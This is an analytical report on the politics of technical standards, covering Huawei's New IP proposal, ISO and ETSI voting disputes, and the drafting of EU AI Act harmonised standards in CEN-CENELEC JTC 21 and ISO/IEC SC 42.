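The IETF maintains the Internet Protocol (IP), the set of rules for addressing data and carrying it between networks. In September 2019 Huawei and two state-owned operators, China Mobile and China Unicom, asked the ITU's standardisation arm to lead work on a top-down design for a "New IP". New IP was supposed to guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery and holograms, build in security, and connect networks that use different kinds of address.

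The Chinese government openly supported the proposal. ETNO, an association of European telecoms operators, lists China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as a co-author. An analysis by the Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, also lists the ministry, but a later Internet Society account names a research academy under the ministry instead.

In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that New IP would include tracking features and a command to cut off communications. TIA, an American industry association, warned in *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control* that the proposal could give governments power over the internet. Just Security's *China's Dystopian New IP Plan Shows Need for Renewed US Commitment* argued that the proposal belonged in the IETF and blamed both Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party for taking it to the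 ITU.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, called New IP a purely technical matter and asked people not to politicise it, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei rotating chairman* (2020). In *About That Chinese Reinvention of the Internet* (2020), the Internet Governance Project considered the alarm over New IP exaggerated because the plan was a forward-looking white paper rather than a worked-out replacement for existing protocols.

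The IETF objected mainly on technical grounds. In its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), the organization said it had seen no evidence that the internet needed a new design. The proposal treated satellite links as a new challenge, for example, but the IETF had published a document on them in 1999. The IETF warned that a wholesale replacement would create "network islands" that could not easily communicate. Some of the promised response times were physically impossible over long distances, since light travels about 300 km in a millisecond.

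The objectors had their own interests, though their objections may still have been correct. The IETF was defending its control of the protocol, and asked the ITU not to accept changes to IETF technology before the IETF had discussed them. ETNO's members feared having to replace network equipment before they had paid it off.

China Mobile and China Unicom also run networks, and might have faced replacement costs similar to those ETNO complained about on behalf of European operators. Their support for the plan despite these potential costs is some evidence of state direction, though they may have expected new services or public money to cover them.

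Mueller and Yoo think an economic motive is at least as plausible as a plan to spread censorship. China already controls its domestic internet through licences, state-run connection points, liability for online companies and real-name registration, so it did not need a new protocol for that. New network technology is also prominent in its industrial policy. This argument addresses the claim about domestic control better than the fear that China wanted to export its methods. On exports, Mueller and Yoo reply that the ITU cannot make anyone use its standards. It backed two earlier alternatives to the internet's protocols, X.25 and OSI, and both lost out to them.

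In July 2020 Huawei renamed its proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks", and the proposal's supporters said it would complement the existing internet in industrial uses. The Internet Society considered the substance unchanged. Mueller and Yoo say the new name may have been only a response to criticism, but may also have been a sign that Huawei mainly wanted the industrial market.

The New IP proposal failed in December 2020, when two ITU study groups declined to take it up. The minutes of one group recorded a "significant number of objections". The ITU's practice is to approve new study questions by consensus, so China could not win with a majority of friendly states. Companies and other non-state members could also object. The organisation that distributes internet addresses in Europe used its ITU membership to object, as its employee Hogewoning explains in *Do We Need a New IP?*.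 Elements of New IP returned in 2021 under other names, including "polymorphic networking".

Capture is a poor description of New IP, because a ministry or its research academy signed the proposal, and other countries read it and rejected it. Huawei probably had commercial reasons and the Chinese government probably had political and industrial ones, but the known evidence does not establish which was leading the other.

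### The American complaint about Europe

American companies and standards organisations used to make similar complaints about Europe. Critics said that European countries voted together in ISO and IEC to impose European technology on everyone else. They also objected to the Vienna Agreement, which let CEN draft some standards that ISO then voted on. The head of ASTM International, an American standards organisation, saw it as a way to turn European standards into global ones. Japan's delegation to ISO called it "not impartial".

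Witte (2003), in *A “Single European Voice” in International Standardization?*, tested these claims against ISO's records and found little support for them. Between 1998 and 2001, 58.6% of final drafts passed with no votes against, and only 0.24% were rejected. At the earlier enquiry stage, about a quarter of drafts passed with more than one negative vote from members of the responsible committee. Witte reasoned that many more countries would have voted no if Europeans had regularly forced their preferences on others.

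CEN led only 298 of ISO's 6,431 active projects in 1998, or 4.6%. But non-European interests had good reason to complain about those projects, because they were represented in the drafting only by four observers appointed through ISO.

Voting records cannot settle the matter, because a country that expects to lose may give up before the ballot. The rules limit what a bloc can achieve. The EU had 15 members at the time, and ISO had 94 with a vote. On a committee with 24 participating members, the 15 EU countries would have been one vote short of the two-thirds needed to pass a draft on their own. They could have blocked any draft, although very few final drafts failed, according to ISO's figures.

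Witte also doubted that the Europeans were organised enough to act as one. National bodies competed with CEN for money and influence, and most companies still thought in terms of their national markets. Witte suspected that some American organisations blamed Europe to distract from their own failure to represent American firms well. But he accepted that Europeans had worked together effectively against American interests on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems.

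American representatives on ISO's internal review agreed that bloc voting was not a serious problem, though complaints continued in the United States. In 2000, ISO and CEN changed how they applied the Vienna Agreement but kept its substance. Even if countries had voted as a bloc, they would have been using votes that ISO's rules gave them, on standards that mostly set some companies against others. That would have been a problem of fairness between countries, but it would have been capture only if companies had steered the bloc against the public interest.

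### Taking some decisions away from ETSI's companies

The EU has since worried about foreign influence over its own standards. The European Commission complained in its 2022 standardisation strategy that ETSI's rules gave some multinational companies too much voting power. That December, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2022/2480. Under it, only representatives of national standards bodies may accept or refuse a Commission request for a standard, approve the new projects it requires, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

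ETSI already put finished European Standards to a vote of national bodies, so the regulation's bigger change came at the start of the process, where ETSI's direct members had previously had more say. Large companies lost the most influence. The regulation applies to companies of every nationality, so these included European firms such as Ericsson and Nokia as well as Chinese and American ones. The regulation gave these decisions to national bodies, most of which are private associations, so governments did not necessarily gain control of them.

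The regulation also made ETSI less open to small members, since universities and user associations that had joined directly lost their say in these decisions. They can still comment and help with drafting, but they now have to persuade national bodies, as they would in CEN. A multinational with affiliates in several countries can do this more easily. The regulation therefore makes it harder for a company to use its voting weight in ETSI, but companies can still exert influence through drafting and national committees. The Commission has since left ETSI out of its request for standards under the AI Act.

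### What Washington and Beijing want from AI standards

The United States now openly declares its national interest in technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made American dominance of international AI standards one of the center's goals. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, criticizes Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce departments to use the country's position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. In February 2026 the center began an initiative on standards for AI agents that supports industry-led work and American leadership in international bodies.

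China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, calls for dialogue between national standards bodies and faster work on technical standards for safety, industry and ethics. It names the ITU, ISO and IEC as venues for this work and gives industry a role.

The American and Chinese governments both want companies to help advance a national position. An American company that argues for a text in line with the Action Plan may be following its own commercial judgement, and so may a Chinese company whose proposal suits Beijing. Observers should require the same evidence in both cases before concluding that a government instructed the company.

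### Why counting posts says little about influence

Much of the alarm about China rests on counts of its posts and proposals, which have risen quickly. The United States Studies Centre gives these figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ISO leadership posts held by China | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) |
| IEC committee secretariats held by China | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) |
| ISO committees in which China is a participating member | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) |
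| Chinese companies' share of yearly contributions to ITU standards | 4% (2002) | 55% (2021) |

Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. China ranked sixth in the IEC by number of secretariats, well behind Germany with 38 and the United States with 27. China also had fewer posts than its output of patents and scientific papers would suggest, although state subsidies may have inflated both.

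Counting posts and memberships gives a minor committee the same weight as one whose standards shape a whole industry, and it does not show what the holders did with their positions. Iran gained 149 participating memberships in ISO between 2017 and 2024, an exceptional rise, but that figure alone does not show that Iranian experts changed the text of any standard. Payments for sending experts or submitting proposals can raise the numbers without improving the work. In a study commissioned by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ITU participants complained of committees overwhelmed by dozens of poor proposals.

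That study found that Chinese state influence was more effective in the ITU than elsewhere, so the volume of participation may matter where procedures are weak. It described ISO and IEC as robust and found that China's effective influence there had grown little despite its greater activity. Even in the ITU, heavy Chinese participation did not get the New IP proposal adopted.

A table of posts by country could also assign people to the wrong interest, such as the experienced Western specialists whom Huawei and other Chinese companies have hired to represent them, or the engineers of a multinational like Halden. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish more of their votes and proposals so that researchers can study how states influence them.

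## European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These providers must manage risks, use suitable training data and keep the system accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Most providers will assess their own systems, so a company that follows a cited standard can often gain the presumption of conformity without an outside inspection.

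### What the Commission asked for

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked them for standards on ten aspects of AI. These included risk management, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking that a system meets the law. In 2025, the Commission replaced this request with one that matched the final Act.

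The request did not go to ETSI. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that this was because the EU thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, who explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

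The Commission will also do the final assessment itself. It previously used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess harmonised standards, but Ernst & Young has people on JTC 21. The Commission confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

### Turning rights into requirements

Harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with health and safety. The AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, according to Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris cited by Corporate Europe Observatory.

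A safety test often has a clear physical result. A loose toy part, for example, either fits inside the test cylinder or doesn't. The result of a discrimination test can depend on which people it compares. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women meet the employer's criteria. If software shortlists exactly those 300 people, it passes a test that compares only candidates who meet the criteria, because it selects all of them. But it fails a test that compares all applicants, because it shortlists 40% of the men and only 20% of the women.

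An engineer can calculate both results, but choosing between the tests means deciding what equal treatment requires and whether the employer's criteria were fair. The Act leaves similar questions open elsewhere, for instance by requiring that the risk remaining after safety measures be "acceptable".

A committee can avoid deciding what result to require by prescribing a procedure instead. It might require a provider to check its data for bias, record the findings and take corrective steps. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which can make an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned that a company could complete every step and still sell a harmful system.

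There is still a practical case for using standards. Natalia Giorgi of the trade-union confederation ETUC accepted that a law containing all the technical detail would be even more complex, though she objected to leaving decisions on fundamental rights to private organisations. The Commission pointed out that its request required CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. Experts can explain what each test of discrimination would mean for applicants, but their advice does not give the committee a mandate to choose between the tests.

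### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert. Two attempts to count the interests represented on the committee have produced apparently opposite results.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part or whom others described as participants, and added a few from other online sources. The other count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025.

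| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 143, mostly found through LinkedIn | Experts who answered, in a number the Commission did not give |
| Result | Companies 54 (38%), consultancies 24 (17%), academia and think tanks 23 (16%), civil society 13 (9%), others 29 (20%) | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |
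| Treatment of consultants | Added to companies, for a total of 55% | Not explained in the Commission's summary |
| Where the results are | In a public article, with the method | On CEN and CENELEC's internal platform |

The Commission had put the number of experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory's LinkedIn search missed at least 57 of them. If there were exactly 200 and none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the 55% share would fall to 39%. If all of them did, it would rise to 68%.

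Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to list their JTC 21 membership online, because advertising a seat can help them win clients. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, which seems optimistic. It also could not confirm every claim of membership, although several of its sources thought the list looked accurate.

The questionnaire has a different weakness, since people chose whether to answer it. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Suppose 120 of the 200 experts on a hypothetical committee work for companies. If 30% of the company experts reply and 60% of the others do, the others make up 57% of the replies but only 40% of the committee. Without a response rate, nobody outside the committee can tell how large the effect was.

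How consultants are classified could explain much of the disagreement. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample called themselves "independents", they, the academics and the civil society representatives would total 60 people. This group would exceed half of the 143 if just 12 of the 29 unclassified people were officials or independents, so both headlines could be based on the same list of people.

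Corporate Europe Observatory's total also combines very different companies. More than half of the corporate representatives it found worked for European firms, in sectors as different as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter worked for American corporations, and they made up less than a tenth of all 143 people. A medical scanner maker that buys an AI model from Microsoft may want stricter duties on Microsoft than Microsoft does.

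The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that other groups made up more than half. The membership may have changed, but the questionnaire went out only two months after the first statement, so the discrepancy is at least as likely to come from different categories or selective replies.

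Neither count shows who wrote the text. A national committee officer told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that about 20 people on that committee really followed the work and at most five wrote standards, by the officer's estimate. If that is typical, the employers of the few who write matter more than the affiliations of the other members.

### Who speaks and who votes

Only national delegations vote in JTC 21, so who sits on the national mirror committees matters at least as much as who sits on JTC 21. A few national bodies publish their membership lists. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry filled more than half of the French committee, while civil society had 4% and academics and researchers 18%. Industry also filled more than half of the British committee, where two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.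 These figures are better evidence than the LinkedIn search because they come from official lists, but they cover only three countries, and Corporate Europe Observatory classified the members itself.

An anonymous expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting at which people from seven countries raised their hands and made very similar points. It looked like consensus, the expert said, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". The invented smoke-alarm maker Halden did almost exactly this with its seven affiliates.

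Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account under her own name. She had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Other anonymous sources suggested that large corporations also pay consultants to join national committees in countries where they have no office.

These accounts are credible because several people gave them and the rules allow the conduct they describe. But Corporate Europe Observatory chose the interviewees and had a campaign to support, and the accounts do not identify a company or a clause. Colleagues may also agree because they share the same technical experience. None of the published accounts establishes whether the seven speakers changed the text, which is the important question.

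Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed and cannot simply vote for an employer's preference, but still has some discretion. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can support a position half-heartedly, or abstain in a way that encourages others to object.

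Companies do not hold all the influential posts. Small Business Standards (SBS), the EU-funded organisation for small firms, convenes JTC 21's Working Group 2, which handles the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These are among the most important in the request. SBS has real power over the group's work as convenor, but it represents businesses, and small AI companies may want light duties as much as large ones do. They differ most clearly from the multinationals in needing standards they can follow without a large compliance department.

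ETUC and SBS started the task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, and ETUC leads it. The consumer organisation ANEC now provides a co-chair and has experts in all the working groups. The task group can propose ways to bring in more people, but it does not write the standards, so ETUC's post carries less weight than SBS's. Outside these EU-funded bodies, the children's-rights charity 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, are also active. Civil-society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of rights in the working groups.

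### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best evidence about influence comes from ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that sets out how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that already followed the ISO/IEC standard would have saved money if JTC 21 had accepted it as meeting Article 17.

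An anonymous expert who worked on both the international and the European committee said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" for that solution. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Holding both roles gave the employee an opportunity to carry the international text into European law, but it is not in itself secret or improper.

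Other experts objected. Hallensleben explained that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, while the Act concerns products. ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a recruitment-software company finds a fault that wrongly rejects older applicants. Repairing it would cost €2 million, but the company expects to lose only €500,000 from lawsuits and lost sales if it does nothing. If it considers only the risk to itself, it may leave the fault alone. Under the Act's definition of risk, it must also consider the effects on applicants.

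The Commission agreed with the objectors. It concluded that the differences were "foundational" and that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting Article 17. JTC 21 instead began a European standard, which became EN 18286, and went through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted.

So if the companies were trying to get a weaker text accepted, they failed on this point, apparently because European experts challenged the text inside the committee and the Commission had both a legal requirement to compare it with and the power to refuse citation. None of the tobacco committee's critics had both.

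The decision on ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open how much other international material will enter the European standards. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's published list had high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory could find an editor for seven of these ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors represented companies. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join the international committee where the texts originate, and any that joined would have to follow two committees instead of one.

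### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. Before that reply, Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to ensure that experts' affiliations and meeting records were published, make consultants disclose their clients and improve the balance of interests.

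The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September 2025, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). She asked the Commission 13 questions, including how it could disclaim responsibility for the process when the Court of Justice, in *James Elliott*, had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring.

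In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work and check the final drafts. But it argued that a standard has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the duty of disclosure from *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

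The legal argument is a reasonable reading of a judgment about finished standards, but a less satisfactory answer to the complaint. By the time the Journal cites a standard, it is too late for outsiders to question how the committee reached it. They can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they cannot see which company proposed a clause or whose objection the group rejected. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is partly meant to make the work more open, has to refer readers to their national bodies for details because all ongoing projects are confidential.

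The Commission argued more convincingly against the proposal that JTC 21 should follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with much of the available expertise. This is a good objection to banning conflicted experts but not to naming their employers. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that somebody would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Those bodies' members sell standards, and it is hard to see why disclosing who wrote a standard would reduce its sales.

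European Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the detailed reply in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, but wrote that important issues remained. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss which legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

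On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. Parliament and the Council could require disclosure through the new standardisation regulation that the Commission proposed in October.

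### Delay and its consequences

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, about two years after its first request instead of the usual six. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed the start of the quality-management work by more than a year. The problems officials found in February 2025 required further drafting.

Some of the group's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were stalling on purpose because they preferred to keep the work in ISO and IEC. Simcoe's research on the IETF shows that commercial conflict can slow a committee even when nobody is stalling on purpose. Critics in JTC 21 also caused some of the delay, with good reason, by resisting a text that the Commission later judged unsuitable.

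In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the most delayed drafts and return them to the working groups. A draft that passed its public enquiry could also be published without the usual second vote.

These measures could help or hinder a company. If a small group prepares the text elsewhere, sending seven engineers to the working group is less useful, but a company with an employee in the small group gains a great deal. Omitting the second vote saves months, but national bodies then cannot reject changes made after the enquiry, which is when many outsiders first see the draft.

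The EU then gave companies more time. Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* sets out, it postponed them for two groups of systems:

- Systems in listed sensitive uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement, have until 2 December 2027, which is 16 months later than planned.
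- Systems that form part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the postponement was meant to allow time for harmonised standards and other support. That is a fair reason, because a small company can hardly prepare to meet unfinished standards. But the postponement also spared providers 12 to 16 months of legal duties because the standards were late. Any company that had wanted to stall therefore benefited, whether or not stalling caused the delay. A job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original timetable promised.

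The regulation also made some of the standards more valuable to manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside inspection by following harmonised standards. The amendment clarifies that such a manufacturer does not need an outside inspection merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system.

If standards arrive late or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights, for example, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" under Article 41 of the AI Act. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. The Commission could therefore break a deadlock in the committee, like the neutral outsider in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

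The threat of common specifications puts pressure on the committee only if its members believe the Commission might adopt them. In February 2026 the Commission said that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. With common specifications, a public authority would make decisions such as which of two tests of discrimination to use. Companies could still lobby that authority, but they would no longer need to persuade national delegations, which their own employees sometimes lead.

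### The first citation and the four premises

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's legislative review, describes it as the first harmonised standard cited under the AI Act. There is no public record of a second citation by early December. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17 on quality management, but must still show that it meets the Act's other requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

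There is good evidence that companies hold most of the seats on the three mirror committees with published lists. Whether they also hold most of the seats on JTC 21 is uncertain, because that depends on how many experts are missing from the count and who pays the consultants.

Those seats give companies opportunities to influence the text, because their employees edit drafts, lead some delegations and can speak for several countries. But the clearest recorded attempt to use that influence failed when the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. SBS, rather than a multinational, convenes the group that wrote the replacement.

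The companies' interests conflict with the public's on some clauses. For example, a definition of risk that lets a provider weigh its profits against an applicant's rights would save the provider money but weaken the protection of those rights.

The last premise is that the finished standard differs from what the public interest required. The Act predates EN 18286, so it provides a benchmark that was not chosen afterwards. The Commission cited the standard, which means it considered the standard sufficient for Article 17. That judgement is some evidence that the standard is adequate, but the Commission was also under pressure to end a delay, and no independent comparison yet shows how systems built under EN 18286 perform. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires linking a shortfall to deliberate action by companies, which is impossible until a shortfall has been shown. On present evidence,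 JTC 21 is open to capture, but nobody has shown that any company has captured it.

Quality management is also one of the easier subjects, because a standard can describe a company's procedures without deciding how much harm is acceptable. JTC 21's standard on bias in AI systems will be a harder test. If it prescribes only checks, a critic will need the drafting record to find out whether anyone proposed a limit on unequal results.

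## Formal standards and the EU code for frontier AI

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system does, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose model, like the one behind a chatbot, can do many things, so the Act gives its developer separate duties. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. ISO and IEC have addressed these models through an international committee of national bodies, while the EU asked independent experts to write a code.

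### The international committee on AI

JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, first met in Beijing in April 2018. It writes general AI standards and advises other committees that deal with AI in fields such as medicine. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 participating members and 26 observers in September 2025, and more than 800 experts. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

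ANSI, the American national body, runs the secretariat. Wael William Diab, also nominated by the United States, has been chairman from the start, and ISO gives the end of 2027 as the end of his term. The committee has five working groups of its own:

| Working group | Subject | National body of the convenor, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Ireland |
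| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |

Six more groups, run jointly with other committees, cover testing, health, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance.

More than a third of the member countries are developing countries, but they hold few of the posts. Of the 15 convenors listed in the business plan, one came from China, one from South Africa, and the other 13 from Europe, the United States, Japan and Australia. The list does not give the convenors' employers, so it cannot show how many work for AI companies.

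The national mirror committees show more clearly who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory found industry majorities on the British and French committees, which follow both SC 42 and JTC 21, so the finding is relevant to both.

Some critics of industry can also take part in SC 42 directly, as liaison organisations without a vote. ISO's list of these includes the trade-union confederation ETUC, Consumers International and, at working-group level, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. It does not include the EU-funded groups ANEC and ECOS.

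### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a developer

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001, and an auditor can certify a company against it. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) explains that SC 42 aligned it with the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security. A company that wants a certificate has to:

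1. decide which of its AI activities the system covers, and adopt a policy for them;
2. set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assess its risks and choose measures to reduce them;
3. assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society;
4. compare its measures with an annex of 38 controls, and justify any it leaves out;
5. monitor the results, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong.

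These habits are useful, and a company without them would probably miss problems it could have fixed. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not require developers to test for any specific dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. It also sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

Suppose two developers each ask 100 untrained volunteers to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Without AI, five succeed. The first developer will not release a model if more than ten succeed with its help, while the second accepts up to 40. If each developer writes down its limit, runs the test and keeps proper records, both could hold the same certificate. A third might also be certified without running the test because its risk assessment overlooked the danger, though a good auditor should ask why the test was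 missing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is evidence about Anthropic's procedures but shows little about how dangerous Claude is. SC 42 has since added guidance on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, and rules for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006. Better auditors will apply the standard more consistently, but they will still assess each company against criteria it chose.

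### Recognition against speed

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, examines whether bodies like ISO should go further. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write formal standards, people who use them and people at competing organisations. The interviews covered only bias in large language models. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for their variety, so the results do not show how common an opinion is.

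The interviewees generally thought formal standards bodies could play some part. Governments and companies trust ISO and IEC, know their procedures and already refer to their standards in laws and contracts. A country that bases a rule on an ISO standard also has some protection in a trade dispute. An industry group could not easily match these advantages.

Formal recognition matters more for safety standards than for compatibility standards. Companies agree on a plug because incompatible products are harder to sell. A developer gains much less from a rule that protects third parties from its model, so it usually needs pressure from the law, customers or concern for its reputation to follow one. Roberts and Ziosi use this difference to answer people who would leave AI standards to newer bodies because the IETF succeeded with the internet.

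The most obvious objection to formal standards is that they are slow to produce. Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO projects take 18, 24 or 36 months, and that even the accelerated procedures are slow compared with AI development. The history of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan in October 2020. The standard was published 38 months later. ChatGPT was released during the drafting, which would have been a far bigger problem for a list of tests than it was for a standard about procedures.

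SC 42 also lacks frontier expertise. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent because they had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. They also said that some established technology companies had a great deal of influence, partly because these companies placed experts in several national committees. SC 42 may therefore overrepresent some large companies and underrepresent the ones that build the most capable models.

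Smaller participants have neither the time nor the experience to compete. One interviewee said that large companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Poorer countries make up a large share of ISO's membership but may have little effect on votes, because their members often abstain and ISO does not count abstentions.

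Some interviewees complained that newcomers who could not regularly attend reopened questions the group had nearly settled. This makes it harder to meet the usual demand for committees that are both faster and more inclusive, unless someone pays newcomers to keep attending.

The claim about placing experts in several countries is more credible because it matches what people told Corporate Europe Observatory about JTC 21. But Roberts and Ziosi do not name the companies or identify any clause that the companies changed. Bias is also a particularly difficult subject for an international committee, because countries disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that a system following an American rule of thumb on discrimination would be illegal in Britain. Countries may agree more readily that a model should not help to make a pathogen, but publishing the questions used to test for this could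 help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass.

### Who should write the detailed tests

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies handle "trailing-edge" matters, where practice is already established, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Faster organisations, including government AI safety institutes and company-led bodies, would write the "leading-edge" specifications, such as the exact method for the tests that a formal standard requires developers to run on a new model.

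This fits what each kind of organisation does well, but it leaves the most important choices outside the formal committee, as happened when CORESTA wrote the cigarette tests. If developers wrote the test and SC 42 only required its use, even a balanced SC 42 would not protect the public from a lenient test. Much therefore depends on whether the organisation writing the specification is independent of the developers.

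That is the attraction of Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, which looks to governments for the technical work. AI safety institutes are public bodies that study and test advanced models. They have their own technical staff and do not live on sales of standards. Fort proposes three groupings, which could operate at the same time:

| Countries involved | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
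|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the UK and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

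The ratings are Fort's judgements, but they describe a real dilemma. The countries best able to set a safety threshold quickly are few and mostly rich, and others may refuse to accept a threshold they did not help choose.

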